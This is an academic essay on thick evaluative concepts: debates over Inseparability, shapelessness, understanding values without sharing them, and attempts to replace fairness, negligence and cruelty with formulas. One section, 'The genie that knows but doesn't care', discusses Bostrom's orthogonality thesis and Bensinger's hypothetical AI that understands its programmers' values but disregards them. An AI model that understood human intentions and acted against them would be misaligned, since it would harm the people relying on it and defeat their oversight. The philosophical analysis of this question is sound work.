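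A defender of Inseparability can accept the form of these analyses but deny that the thin parts come first. The defender might say that we can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity only by judging whether sticking to it would show integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible, because it would mean that someone could know a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions. It would also be a coincidence that the Spartans' stand was courageous and that refusing a bribe to abandon it would have shown integrity.

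That reply is strong for courage and integrity, where people can discuss the goal's value without mentioning the virtue. It is weaker for tact, where it is harder to name an independent good that settles the matter. Kirchin suggested a further objection to Elstein and Hurka, that even someone who knew exactly which goals were good would have to make more evaluative judgements to apply "integrity". They answer that their two kinds of analysis can be combined, which leaves room for such judgements. For instance, their description of courage leaves open whether the goal must really be good or whether the agent need only blamelessly believe it is. People who admire the bravery of soldiers fighting for a bad cause presumably take the second view. Elstein and Hurka call their analyses sketches and claim only to have answered the disentangling argument, not to have proved that every thick concept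 reduces to thin ones.

### Evaluation that speakers convey

The word "lewd" is a problem for any analysis that includes disapproval in its meaning. Simplifying Gibbard's analysis, Elstein and Hurka suggest that a lewd act is one that is wrong because it exceeds certain limits on sexual display. Someone who thinks there are no such limits should then say that nothing is lewd. But Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, observes that a person who doesn't disapprove of lewd language may be unable to deny that a particular remark is lewd. If a friend asks such a person whether last night's cabaret was lewd, "yes" sounds disapproving and "no" suggests that the show was decorous. Neither answer expresses the person's view that nobody should judge a cabaret this way.

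Väyrynen's view explains this difficulty. If disapproval is not part of what "lewd" means, the cabaret may simply be lewd. The friend hears disapproval in the answer because people who use the word usually disapprove, and someone who doesn't can avoid the word or explain. The view also fits words whose evaluation changes with the occasion. Davis notes that being extravagant with money may be bad, but a Christmas pantomime would be worse without extravagant costumes. Simon Blackburn makes a similar point about "frugal", which is often praise but not when said of one's host.

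Väyrynen also responds to the argument from shapelessness. No neutral description seemed to capture everything the villagers' word applied to, and McDowell's followers attributed this to the word's evaluative content. Väyrynen points out that the same thing will happen with any word that has no equivalent in other terms. "Painful" is not an evaluative word, yet it is hard to say what painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red". Biologists' concepts of bodily structure may be another case. Removing a gene can leave an animal's development unchanged because other genes do the same job, so a description of the genes may not capture what instances of a structure have in common.

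"Cruel" might be another such word. Cruel acts may have nothing in common except being cruel, but this could be a non-evaluative similarity that has no other name. Many evaluative words also apply to different things in different contexts, but Väyrynen thinks his explanation still holds.

McDowell might welcome the comparison, because he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on immersion in a human practice. Väyrynen responds that shapelessness then has no special consequences for evaluation. "Painful" is hard to define too, but nobody infers from this that pain is partly a matter of value.

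However, the outsider in the village did better once she understood what the villagers had against lewdness, and Väyrynen's explanation has to allow for that. He could say that she had learned some psychology, which helped her apply the word even though it was not part of the word's meaning. But someone trying to predict the villagers needs to know what they object to, whether this is part of the meaning of "lewd" or only part of the background of its use.

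### Whether speakers can take the evaluation back

Experiments can test whether the evaluation in "cruel" is a conversational implicature, something that hearers infer from what a speaker says although the words do not strictly mean it. For example, someone who says that Zoe ate some of the cookies normally suggests that she left a few. The speaker can cancel that suggestion without contradiction by adding "I'm not saying she didn't eat them all." Nobody can cancel the strict meaning of a word in this way. If the evaluation in "cruel" is a conversational implicature, a speaker should be able to cancel it too.

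In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) recruited 868 English speakers online, taught them what "contradict" means, and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed at least one of two test questions. Each participant saw one of seven types of sentence. In some, the speaker described a person or her behaviour with a word such as "rude", "cruel", "friendly" or "honest", and then denied saying anything negative or positive about that person or behaviour. Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

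| What the speaker said | What she then denied saying | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The chocolate is good value | That we should buy it (implicature that depends on the occasion) | 2.70 |
| Zoe ate some of the cookies | That she did not eat them all (implicature found in most contexts) | 3.04 |
| A positive thick word about behaviour | Something positive | 5.98 |
| A positive thick word about a person | Something positive | 6.22 |
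| A negative thick word about a person | Something negative | 7.21 |
| A negative thick word about behaviour | Something negative | 7.29 |
| This is a couch | That it is a piece of furniture (strict meaning) | 7.33 |

Each mean covers several sentences of the same type. Overall, the thick words scored far above both kinds of implicature and slightly but significantly below strict meaning. The negative words alone did not differ significantly from strict meaning. "Cruel" scored 8.05 for behaviour, almost the same as the sentence about the couch (8.07), while "honest" scored only 5.12.

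These results count against the view that the evaluation in "cruel" is a conversational implicature, a version of which Willemsen and Reuter attribute to Väyrynen. The results do not refute every view that keeps evaluation out of what a sentence strictly states. Some philosophers think thick words presuppose an evaluation, or carry one by linguistic convention, and evaluations of either kind would also be hard to cancel. The study also left out words linked to religion or sexual morality, because many people object to the evaluations those words convey. Participants therefore never saw "lewd", the sort of word that best supports Väyrynen's view.

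Willemsen and Reuter had expected negative words to score higher than positive ones, but no existing account of thick concepts predicted this difference. It may arise because people can easily imagine someone being too honest, or honest for bad reasons, but can hardly imagine cruelty that is good. Yet the difference also appeared when the words described character, and honesty as a lasting trait should be hard to think of as anything but good. Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that calling people cruel harms their reputations, so participants may have been less willing to let the speaker take it back. If so, the high scores for negative words partly reflect disapproval of the speaker and exaggerate how much of the evaluation belongs to the words' meaning.

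In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen studied large collections of text and found that "truly" and "really" often highlight the evaluative side of an adjective. They use these modifiers to tell evaluative adjectives such as "courageous" and "awful" from descriptive ones such as "narrow", and from "sunny", which merely has pleasant associations. This suggests that "courageous" is more closely linked to praise than "sunny" is to pleasure. But a defender of Väyrynen would also expect usage to distinguish evaluative words, since on his view people evaluate in using them.

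None of this evidence bears directly on Inseparability. Willemsen and Reuter point out that their results are compatible with both Inseparability and an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's. "Cruel, but I'm not saying anything negative" may be a contradiction even if someone could invent a neutral word for exactly the same acts.

### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that such a neutral word must be possible in principle. A girl might learn "cruel" from a few dozen examples, such as a boy pulling a cat's tail and a cousin mocking someone's stammer. Years later she hears what Carol did to Owen and calls it cruel, although nobody has taught her about managers, loading rules or adults who cannot read. Other people, who learned the word from different examples, agree with her.

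Something about the new case must have guided her. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty without differing in some other way, so it seems that she must be responding, however indirectly, to non-evaluative features of what Carol did. If those features formed no pattern with the features of her earlier examples, the examples could not have helped her judge the new case, and it would be a mystery why people who learn the word separately go on to agree. So there must be a pattern, and a finite creature must be able to learn it.

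Defenders of shapelessness can reply that the pattern may be visible only to people who evaluate. The girl felt sorry for the cat and sided with her cousin's victim, and her examples may have had in common that they called for such responses. Similarly, two surfaces can look the same shade of yellow to us while reflecting quite different mixtures of light, because both mixtures affect the receptors in our eyes in the same way. A creature with different eyes could watch us sort paint samples for years and see no reason for our groupings.

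The comparison also shows the limits of this reply. That creature could learn to sort the samples by studying how our eyes work. Similarly, if cruel acts have nothing in common except the response they produce in people like the girl, then producing that response is also a pattern, which someone could describe as a psychological fact. A defender of shapelessness will say that it is only a shared effect and not a real similarity between the acts. This may save shapelessness as a claim about the acts, but an outsider could still use the pattern to predict the villagers. She would do this by working out how they respond to different kinds of conduct, which is close to tracking their evaluations.

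Elstein and Hurka's view allows an outsider an easier way to predict how people will apply a thick word. They hold that some property always determines exactly what the word applies to, even though the word's meaning does not specify which. If the villagers think that only equal divisions are just, an outsider who watches them share out fish for long enough may notice that the divisions they call just are always equal, and so predict their verdicts without asking why they value equality. The analysis of "just" explains why she could not have learned this from the word's meaning, but it does not rule out learning it from observation. Replacing thick concepts with thin ones does not help an opponent of the pattern argument either, because people also learn "good" from a limited number of examples.

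The pattern argument makes a persuasive case that there is something to learn, but it does not show that someone without the relevant human responses could learn it. The way children learn cannot settle the question, because a child has her own pity and indignation to draw on. A machine that learned only from labelled examples might be a better test, but one trained on human writing would also have learned from people's explanations of their verdicts.

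## The argument that one can understand values without sharing them

Children usually come to hate cruelty at about the same time as they learn the word "cruel", but adults often learn about values without adopting them. An atheist historian who holds nothing sacred can explain why a medieval congregation thought an act sacrilegious and say what else would have shocked them. On this view, to use other people's thick concepts competently, an outsider has to track their evaluations but need not share them.

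### Williams's ethnographer

Williams describes an observer who lives among people with an unfamiliar thick concept. She cannot stay wholly outside their evaluative interests and treat the concept as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. She has to grasp its point in imagination, and she can then report how they use it, anticipate how they will apply it to new cases and even join in their discussions. She may still not adopt the concept as her own, just as a scholar of witchcraft can follow a conversation about witches without believing in them.

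Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, argues that a group singles out certain kinds of conduct because encouraging or discouraging them serves interests it already has, and that one must know those reasons to understand the resulting concept. An outsider can learn them without coming to disapprove of anything herself, as the woman in the village could have done with "lewd".

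Her position can still seem unstable. Suppose a villager says that the midwife's second talk was lewd, and the outsider, who saw the wink, thinks he used the word correctly. If what he said is true, it seems she should be able to say it too, but she won't call the talk lewd because she doesn't share the disapproval. Williams compares her to a visitor at a school where only the pupils may call a certain building "Weeds". The visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that Smith said so and that Smith was right.

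The visitor has another name for the building, but Williams thought that the outsider has no neutral word for exactly the acts that the villagers call lewd. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, therefore compares the outsider's position to our use of tense. People in 1950 knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew this, but we can't truly say the same thing now, because we are speaking at a later time. "Nobody had walked on the moon before 1969" is not quite what they knew, since their knowledge had nothing to do with 1969. Similarly, the outsider can recognise what the villagers know without sharing their outlook. Moore admits that the comparison is imperfect, because we still use tensed language, though to different effect, while the outsider cannot use "lewd" in her own person at all.

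### Engaged and disengaged grasp

In that essay, Moore wrote as if the outsider only ever mentioned the villagers' concept, as one can mention a word without using it. He has since distinguished two ways of using a concept, which Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, explains with Moore's example of Shabbat, the Jewish day of rest. Someone who observes Shabbat uses the concept in an engaged way. She plans her week around it and treats its start as a reason to stop working. A scholar from another background can use the concept in a disengaged way. He can learn what would break Shabbat, why a family looks forward to it and how they would feel about an interruption, and still work on Saturday himself.

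According to Queloz, both engaged and disengaged use of a concept require sympathy, in the sense of feeling one's way into other people's concerns, but engaged use also requires living by the concept. People can come to disengaged use in two ways. An ethnographer starts without understanding the concept and learns it, while other people grow up living by a concept and then give it up. Williams's example is chastity, which modern societies have largely moved away from. A woman who has stopped thinking in those terms may still know exactly what her grandmother would have called unchaste.

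Disengaged use looks like a problem for defenders of Inseparability. If the evaluation in "lewd" is not a distinct component, it is unclear how anyone could reject the evaluation and still grasp the concept. Kirchin replies that appreciating the point of an evaluation is different from sincerely making it.

Kirchin imagines an anthropologist studying a tribe whose concept "schmaboo" resembles our concept of a taboo, except that it does not apply after dark, covers only the activities of physically disabled people and carries the death penalty. She would never condemn anyone on those terms. But she has the concepts of taboo, blame and reasonable limits, and she knows what it is like to regard some conduct as completely unacceptable. She shares the tribe's general interest in marking off some conduct as seriously unacceptable, but not its view of which conduct that is. She can work out what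 the tribe will call schmaboo by comparing its verdicts with her own and pretending to be a member. Kirchin leaves it to philosophers of mind to explain how imagination and pretence make this possible.

Kirchin mentions a more demanding view, associated with Donald Davidson and Susan Hurley, that an anthropologist cannot understand a foreign ethical outlook without sincerely accepting its evaluations. That seems too strong, since historians understand codes of honour that they find appalling. But Kirchin's own example supports a more modest requirement. His anthropologist succeeds because she already evaluates people in similar ways. Similarly, Queloz thinks people can step back from one of their own concepts, or a connected group of them, at a time, but not from all of them at once, because they need the others to think with.

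These examples show that a person can understand a particular value without sharing it, but none of them involves someone who shares no values with anybody. The outsider in the village may not mind lewdness, but she presumably minds being mocked or spied on, and she can use that to work out what the villagers mind.

### Virtue as knowledge

The best case against disengaged grasp comes from "Virtue and Reason". Suppose that two other drivers, Meg and Tom, were watching when Carol told Owen to read the page aloud. Meg got up, took the page from him and read it out herself. Tom could see that Owen was in trouble, and if anyone had asked him, he would have said that it would be kind to step in. He went on drinking his tea. Most people would say that Meg and Tom knew the same things and that Meg cared more. McDowell gives an argument for thinking that Tom did not know everything that Meg knew:

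1. A kind person reliably does what situations require of her, and she does it because they require it. She is unlike a lioness defending her cubs, whose apparent courage is blind instinct.
2. She must therefore be aware of the requirement on each occasion, and since this awareness is reliable, it is knowledge.
3. The requirement is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed an incentive, such as a better reputation, her act would not be an act of kindness.
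4. So her awareness fully explains what she does, and her kindness simply is this sensitivity to what situations require.
5. Anyone with exactly the same awareness would therefore act as she does. Someone who is unmoved does not see the situation in the same way.

McDowell can accept that Tom noticed something. Tom may have wanted to avoid annoying Carol, and that desire could have clouded his view. Once Meg saw that Owen needed help, Carol's annoyance was no longer a reason for her to stay seated, not even one outweighed by Owen's distress. McDowell calls this "silencing". *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) defends this idea and McDowell's wider claim that moral reasons do not depend on what a person happens to desire.

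A defender of disengaged grasp can accept the first three steps but should resist the fourth. Rain can be someone's whole reason for taking an umbrella, even though it moves him only because he would rather stay dry. Similarly, Owen's distress could be Meg's whole reason for getting up, even though it moved her only because she cared about him. Her caring would then help explain why she got up without being a further reason for doing so, and Tom could know everything she knew without sharing any of her concern.

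McDowell's supporters can reply that rain is different, because anyone can describe it without saying that it gives them a reason to act, whereas Meg saw that the situation required her to act. It is hard to say what it would mean to see that and feel no motivation to act. A defender of the argument then has to distinguish Tom's belief that kindness required somebody to step in from Meg's further thought, "I must step in." The disagreement is about whether this further thought was knowledge that Tom lacked, or the same knowledge he had combined with Meg's concern for Owen.

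Who is right may not matter for predictive competence. To predict what Meg will do, Tom needs to know that she is kind and what kindness requires in such cases, and he could know both.

The argument fits Tom better than it fits an ethnographer, because Tom had a competing desire that might have clouded his view. The scholar who answers his emails on Shabbat may have nothing against Shabbat, so McDowell would have to show that a lack of concern can hide something from a person even when no other desire interferes. Williams did not accept McDowell's conclusions about belief and desire but declined to argue the point. He also complained that McDowell admitted the possibility of an observer who understands values without sharing them but drew no consequences from it.

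### The genie that knows but doesn't care

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence rely on a version of the claim that understanding values does not require sharing them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. On this thesis, an extremely intelligent system could have only one final goal, such as calculating further digits of pi.

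Rob Bensinger (2013), in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, answered people who argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its programmers meant. If they told it to make people happy, it would realise that they did not want it to drug everybody. Bensinger agreed that it might well realise this, but argued that the knowledge would affect its behaviour only if it already cared about doing what they meant. The programmers would have to give it that motive before it was clever enough to understand them. In the terms used here, a machine that lacked the motive could track its programmers' evaluations without sharing them.

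The orthogonality thesis does not by itself establish that such a genie is possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He points out that his thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, because a highly intelligent system might lack whatever is needed to comprehend them fully. McDowell could therefore accept the thesis. He would say that a machine indifferent to kindness might plan brilliantly and still fail to see what a kind person sees. Bensinger's genie must also understand human values, without sharing them, well enough to apply that understanding to new cases.

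Williams's ethnographer makes it easier to believe that one can understand values without sharing them, but she is an imperfect model for the genie. She understands unfamiliar values partly by drawing on her own, and a machine that cares only about the digits of pi has no similar concerns to draw on. Bensinger could reply that it doesn't need any. If people's evaluative responses form a pattern, a sufficiently intelligent system could build an accurate model of those responses and use it to predict them without sharing them. The ethnographer may draw on her own values only because she has no better method.

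This reply is plausible, but it assumes that a system could learn the pattern without sharing the values behind it. Some of McDowell's followers deny this, and the thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently does not settle whether they are right. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so even if it is true, training might in practice tend to produce understanding and concern together, or neither. Other critics object to the thesis itself, including Peli Grietzer, who denies that rational agents act for the sake of final goals.

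### What each side predicts

If understanding values without sharing them is enough, there should be people and machines that apply "cruel" and "kind" to new cases as well as anyone and can explain why the words apply, but don't care about cruelty or kindness. Their mistakes should come from inexperience or inattention, and a suitable incentive should help them make fewer. If somebody paid Tom to look out for colleagues in trouble, he should in time become as good at spotting them as Meg.

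McDowell's argument suggests that Tom's indifference will make him notice less without prompting, do worse in unfamiliar situations and give weight to considerations that Meg would not count at all, though he may answer correctly when someone asks him whether Owen needs help. McDowell's supporters could instead say that even a Tom who never made a mistake would not see what Meg sees. His verdicts could not then be evidence against their claim, but the claim would also have no bearing on whether he can classify acts or predict what people will do.

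Kirchin's and Bensinger's accounts differ on whether a reasoner with no human concerns could understand human values well. Kirchin's anthropologist can understand a value he doesn't share because he has others like it, which suggests that a reasoner with none would do badly. Bensinger's genie should do well without any. Research on psychopathy and on the motives of language models provides some relevant evidence, but a language model's correct verdicts would not by themselves decide between the two accounts, because training on human writing might have given it either a detailed model of what people care about or something like concerns of its own.

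## The argument that formulas can replace cruelty, fairness and negligence

Williams's ethnographer and Bensinger's genie both keep track of what other people value, but supporters of Replacement think a capable reasoner might not need to. Suppose someone had a complete physical description of the depot on Monday morning and unlimited computing power. They could in principle calculate every sound the drivers would make that evening, including the sound we would recognise as the word "cruel", without using the concept of cruelty.

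No actual reasoner could do this, so the practical version of Replacement is more modest. It lets the reasoner describe what people believe and prefer, what they would lose under each option and how likely each outcome is. "Unfair" might then become a statement about payoffs, "negligent" a comparison of burdens with risks, and "cruel" a statement about how much weight Carol gave to Owen's welfare.

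### What a perfect physicist would miss

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) discusses Robert Nozick's suggestion about Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing prices on Wall Street, although they never think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. Dennett argues that they would still be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, including other people's, would have had the same effect on the market.

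He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success without such calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

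*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defines a pattern more exactly. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For a picture made of 900 black and white dots, the full list gives the colour of every dot. If the dots mostly alternate in blocks of ten, a much shorter description will do, even if it has to list some exceptions. Two people may also find different patterns in the same data, one simple and often wrong, the other complicated and more accurate, and both may make money by betting on what comes next.

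"Cruel" might describe a real pattern in this sense. Carol could have humiliated Owen with a crossword or a birthday card instead of the loading rules, and the drivers would still have stopped confiding in her. A forecaster who recognised what these acts had in common could predict the drivers' silence without knowing anything about their nerve cells.

But Dennett was defending talk of beliefs and desires, which are not thick evaluative concepts. We can see that the stockbroker is ordering shares without evaluating him. A supporter of Replacement can therefore agree that the Martians miss real patterns, and add that preferences, costs and probabilities are enough to describe those patterns.

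Evaluation does play a small part in Dennett's method of prediction. The forecaster starts from the beliefs and desires that a person ought to have in their situation, such as a desire for food, comfort and freedom from pain. The forecaster also assumes that people want what they believe is good for them. This requires standards of rationality and some thin ideas about what is good for a creature, but not the concept of cruelty. Dennett also argues that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, because creatures that observe, predict and communicate must think of themselves in those terms. There is no equally quick argument that they must have the concept of cruelty.

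His argument therefore leaves open whether any of the patterns are evaluative. One way to find out is to write the best available formula for a particular thick concept and see what exceptions it needs. The case for replacement is stronger if the exceptions are few or can be stated in neutral terms, and weaker if new ones keep appearing that people can foresee only by asking what would be fair or cruel.

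### Fairness as a dislike of inequality

Economists have gone furthest with fairness. Much of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. The responder can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer almost nothing.

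People don't play like this. The economists Fehr and Schmidt pooled the results of earlier experiments in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) and found that 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, while fewer than 4 per cent were for less than a fifth. Responders often rejected low offers. Large sums made little difference. In an Indonesian experiment with stakes worth three months' income, 57 per cent of offers were still in the same range.

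Fehr and Schmidt explained this by assuming that some people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. For two players, the utility of player *i* is

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *a* · max(*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*, 0) − *b* · max(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*, 0)

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the player's own payoff and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the other player's. The number *a* measures how much player *i* dislikes being behind, and *b* measures how much player *i* dislikes being ahead. They assume that *b* is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than *a*.

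Suppose that the players have 10 units to divide and the proposer offers *s* units, which is less than half. A responder who accepts gets *s* and ends up 10 − 2*s* behind the proposer, so accepting has a utility of *s* − *a*(10 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

*s* ≥ 10*a* / (1 + 2*a*)

| Aversion to being behind (*a*) | Lowest offer the responder accepts |
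|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 |

However large *a* is, the threshold never reaches 5, so the responder always accepts an equal division. The proposer's choice depends on *b*. Each extra unit the proposer keeps is worth 1 but increases the proposer's lead by 2, which subtracts 2*b*. If *b* is more than 0.5, the proposer offers half. If it is less, a proposer who knows the responder's *a* offers the lowest amount the responder will accept.

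The same formula also explains a result that someone relying on the word "unfair" might not have expected. In another experiment, nine proposers made offers at the same time to one responder, who could accept only the highest. In all four countries where researchers tried this, the responder was getting practically all the money after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt think this outcome is unfair by almost any definition, yet their formula implies that even people who strongly dislike inequality will bring it about. A responder in the two-person game can prevent inequality by rejecting the offer, but a proposer here can't prevent it by refusing to outbid the others, because one of them will make the deal instead.

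The formula does less well with the dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other has no say. It implies that people will give either half or nothing, but in one experiment about 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out an easy fix, which is to let the dislike of being ahead grow more steeply as the lead increases. This changes the shape of a curve in the formula and requires no new evaluation.

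### When the alternatives matter

A different result was harder to accommodate. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders rejected the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. In one version of their game, the proposer could either keep 8 units and offer 2 or split the units equally. In another, the only alternative to 8/2 was to keep 2 and offer 8. According to Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, 44 per cent of responders rejected the 8/2 offer in the first version but only 27 per cent did in the second.

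Under the inequality formula, accepting 2 units out of 10 has a utility of 2 − 6*a*, so a responder rejects the offer if *a* is more than one third. The formula does not include the alternative that the proposer turned down. To fit the results, we would have to suppose that people dislike having less than the other player more in one version of the game than in the other. Fehr and Schmidt had acknowledged that intentions matter, but left them out to keep the model simple.

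An earlier model had included them. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, assumed that people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. He measured a player's kindness as

(what the player gives − the equitable payoff) / (the most the player could give − the least)

He set the equitable payoff halfway between the highest and lowest amounts the player could give without wasting anything. A proposer who has no choice is therefore neither kind nor unkind, so the responder has no reason to resent the offer.

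This repair allows for intentions, but it doesn't explain the difference between 44 and 27 per cent. Suppose the responder would accept any offer. In the first version, the proposer could give 5 or 2, so the equitable payoff is 3.5 and the kindness of giving 2 is (2 − 3.5) / (5 − 2) = −0.5. In the second version, the proposer could give 8 or 2, so the equitable payoff is 5 and the kindness of giving 2 is (2 − 5) / (8 − 2), which is also −0.5. Rabin described his measure as "purposely simplistic" and showed that his general results hold for other ways of setting the equitable payoff, but someone still has to choose which way to use.

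Falk and Fischbacher based their choice on a questionnaire. They asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person had divided 10 francs with them, and to rate how kind this was from −100 to +100. The ratings of an 8/2 division, which left the student with 2 francs, depended heavily on which other divisions the person could have chosen.

| What the other person could have chosen | Average rating of 8/2 |
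|---|---|
| Any division in whole francs | −71.9 |
| 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8 | −70.6 |
| 8/2 or 2/8 | −47.7 |
| Only 8/2 | −31.5 |
| 8/2, 9/1 or 10/0 | −9.1 |

The students thought 8/2 much less unkind when the only more generous option would have left the proposer with 2 francs. Falk and Fischbacher comment that it isn't reasonable to demand such a sacrifice. In their model, the kindness of an offer is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For the 8/2 offer, the difference is −6. If the proposer could have divided the money equally, the factor is 1, so the kindness is −6. If the only alternative was 2/8, the factor is usually lower. A factor of 0.5, for example, would make the kindness −3, and fewer responders would reject the offer.

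A computer could apply the condition in this setting, even though "reasonable" sounds evaluative. It would only have to check whether the proposer could have chosen a more generous division and still kept at least half the money. Falk and Fischbacher did rely on an evaluative concept to find the condition, since they asked students how *nett* (nice) each division was. Once they had found it, anyone could apply it to new divisions without asking whether those were nice, so Replacement has done well for strangers dividing money in a laboratory.

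This success is harder to extend to the outside world. Fehr and Schmidt could treat equal shares as the standard because their players arrived as equals and got their roles by chance. They call the choice of comparison group and standard "ultimately an empirical question", and cite evidence that workers in non-union firms compare their pay only with others in the same firm, while teachers' unions look at other school districts. The villagers with forty boxes of fish disagreed about whether to divide them equally or according to work. A forecaster needs to know which division each villager thinks is fair before using a formula to predict how they will react to a different one. The forecaster could ask the villagers, but that is a way of tracking their evaluations.

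### Negligence as a comparison of costs

To be negligent is, roughly, to fail to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. Let *B* be the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens. On Hand's test, omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

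Suppose the depot has a blind corner where there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a van will hit someone and cause a loss of £100,000. The expected loss is £1,000 a year. A mirror would cost £400 a year, and paying someone to stand at the corner would cost £30,000 a year. Assume for simplicity that either precaution would remove the risk completely. It would then be negligent not to put up the mirror, but it would not be negligent to do without the person at the corner. Both answers seem right, and we can reach them without using the word "reasonable".

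Suppose a young man enjoys driving through the village at twice the speed limit. He would pay £50 rather than slow down, and his speed adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury costing £200,000. The expected loss is only £20, so if his lost enjoyment counts as a burden, he is not negligent under the formula. Almost everyone would say that he is. They would probably not say the same of a father driving just as fast to hospital with a child who had stopped breathing.

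The test gives the right answer about the father, because his child might die if he slowed down. It gives the right answer about the young man only if we leave out his enjoyment or count it for less than he would pay for it. A supporter of the formula could say that it covers only legitimate burdens, but "legitimate" is evaluative. The supporter could instead insist that all enjoyment counts and that the young man was not negligent. That would be consistent, but the supporter would then be applying "negligent" to a different set of cases and asking people to change their standards.

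The same difficulty arises with losses. Suppose we measure them by lost earnings, and the accident at the blind corner would cost a surgeon £100,000 but a cleaner only £10,000. The expected loss is £1,000 if surgeons use the corner and £100 if only cleaners do. The depot would then have to put up the £400 mirror for surgeons but not for cleaners. Most people would want a broken leg to count the same whoever suffers it. That is a judgement about how much people matter, which information about their wages can't settle.

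Hand acknowledged the problem in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), where he wrote that weighing these factors always involves "some preference, or choice between incommensurables". He thought courts leave the decision to a jury because its verdict is most likely to match commonly accepted standards.

Another way to avoid evaluation would be to define reasonable care as the care that people take on average. Kevin Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018) suggests that this is not what people mean. He asked people about the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things, and the amounts they thought reasonable tended to fall between the average and the ideal. For example, people might think that drivers check their brakes ten times a year on average, that fifty times would be ideal, and that twenty times is reasonable. A survey of what drivers do would not produce the figure of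 twenty.

Tobia's finding doesn't refute Hand's test, which could also require more care than people usually take but less than the most careful person would. Someone could turn the finding into a formula that predicts what people will call reasonable from what is average and what they think is ideal. A forecaster who used this formula would be tracking people's ideals, but wouldn't have to share them.

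### Cruelty as a negative weight

There is no standard formula for cruelty, but models of how people recognise helping and hindering suggest one. Suppose that a person chooses whatever has the highest value of

own gain + *w* × change in the other person's welfare

where *w* is the weight that the person gives to the other's welfare. It is positive for someone who cares about the other person, zero for someone who is indifferent and negative for someone who wants the other to be worse off. Cruelty might simply be acting on a negative weight. If Carol's plan cost her 1 unit of effort and Owen 10 units of welfare, and she gained nothing else from it, it was worth her while only if *w* was below −0.1.

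Observers can't see *w*, but they can infer it by inverse planning. They consider the goals someone might have, estimate how likely a fairly rational person with each goal would be to act as that person did, and give more credence to the goals that make the action likely. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Tomer Ullman and colleagues applied this method to simple animations in which one character could help or hinder another. In their model, a helper values the other character's success and a hinderer values its failure. The model matched people's judgements better than an alternative based on simple visual cues. This gives Replacement some support, because the model needed no list of movements that count as hindering.

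However, hindering someone isn't always cruel, and neither is acting on a negative weight. A responder who rejects an 8/2 offer gives up 2 units to make the proposer lose 8. If the formula included only these payoffs, it would imply that *w* was below −0.25 and that the responder was cruel. Most people would say the responder was punishing a mean offer. The formula for cruelty would have to incorporate the formula for fairness to distinguish punishment from cruelty.

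Callous indifference causes the opposite problem. A man leaves his dog chained up in the sun all day without water because he can't be bothered to go outside. He doesn't want the dog to suffer, so the weight he gives its suffering is zero rather than negative, but what he does is cruel. Extending the formula to anyone who causes harm and gives it no weight would also cover a motorist who gives no thought to the tiny amount of harm his exhaust does to strangers, and that isn't cruel. The dog's case differs because the harm is serious and the man is responsible for looking after the dog. We might therefore say that cruelty means giving a creature's suffering much less weight than one owes it, but "owes" is evaluative.

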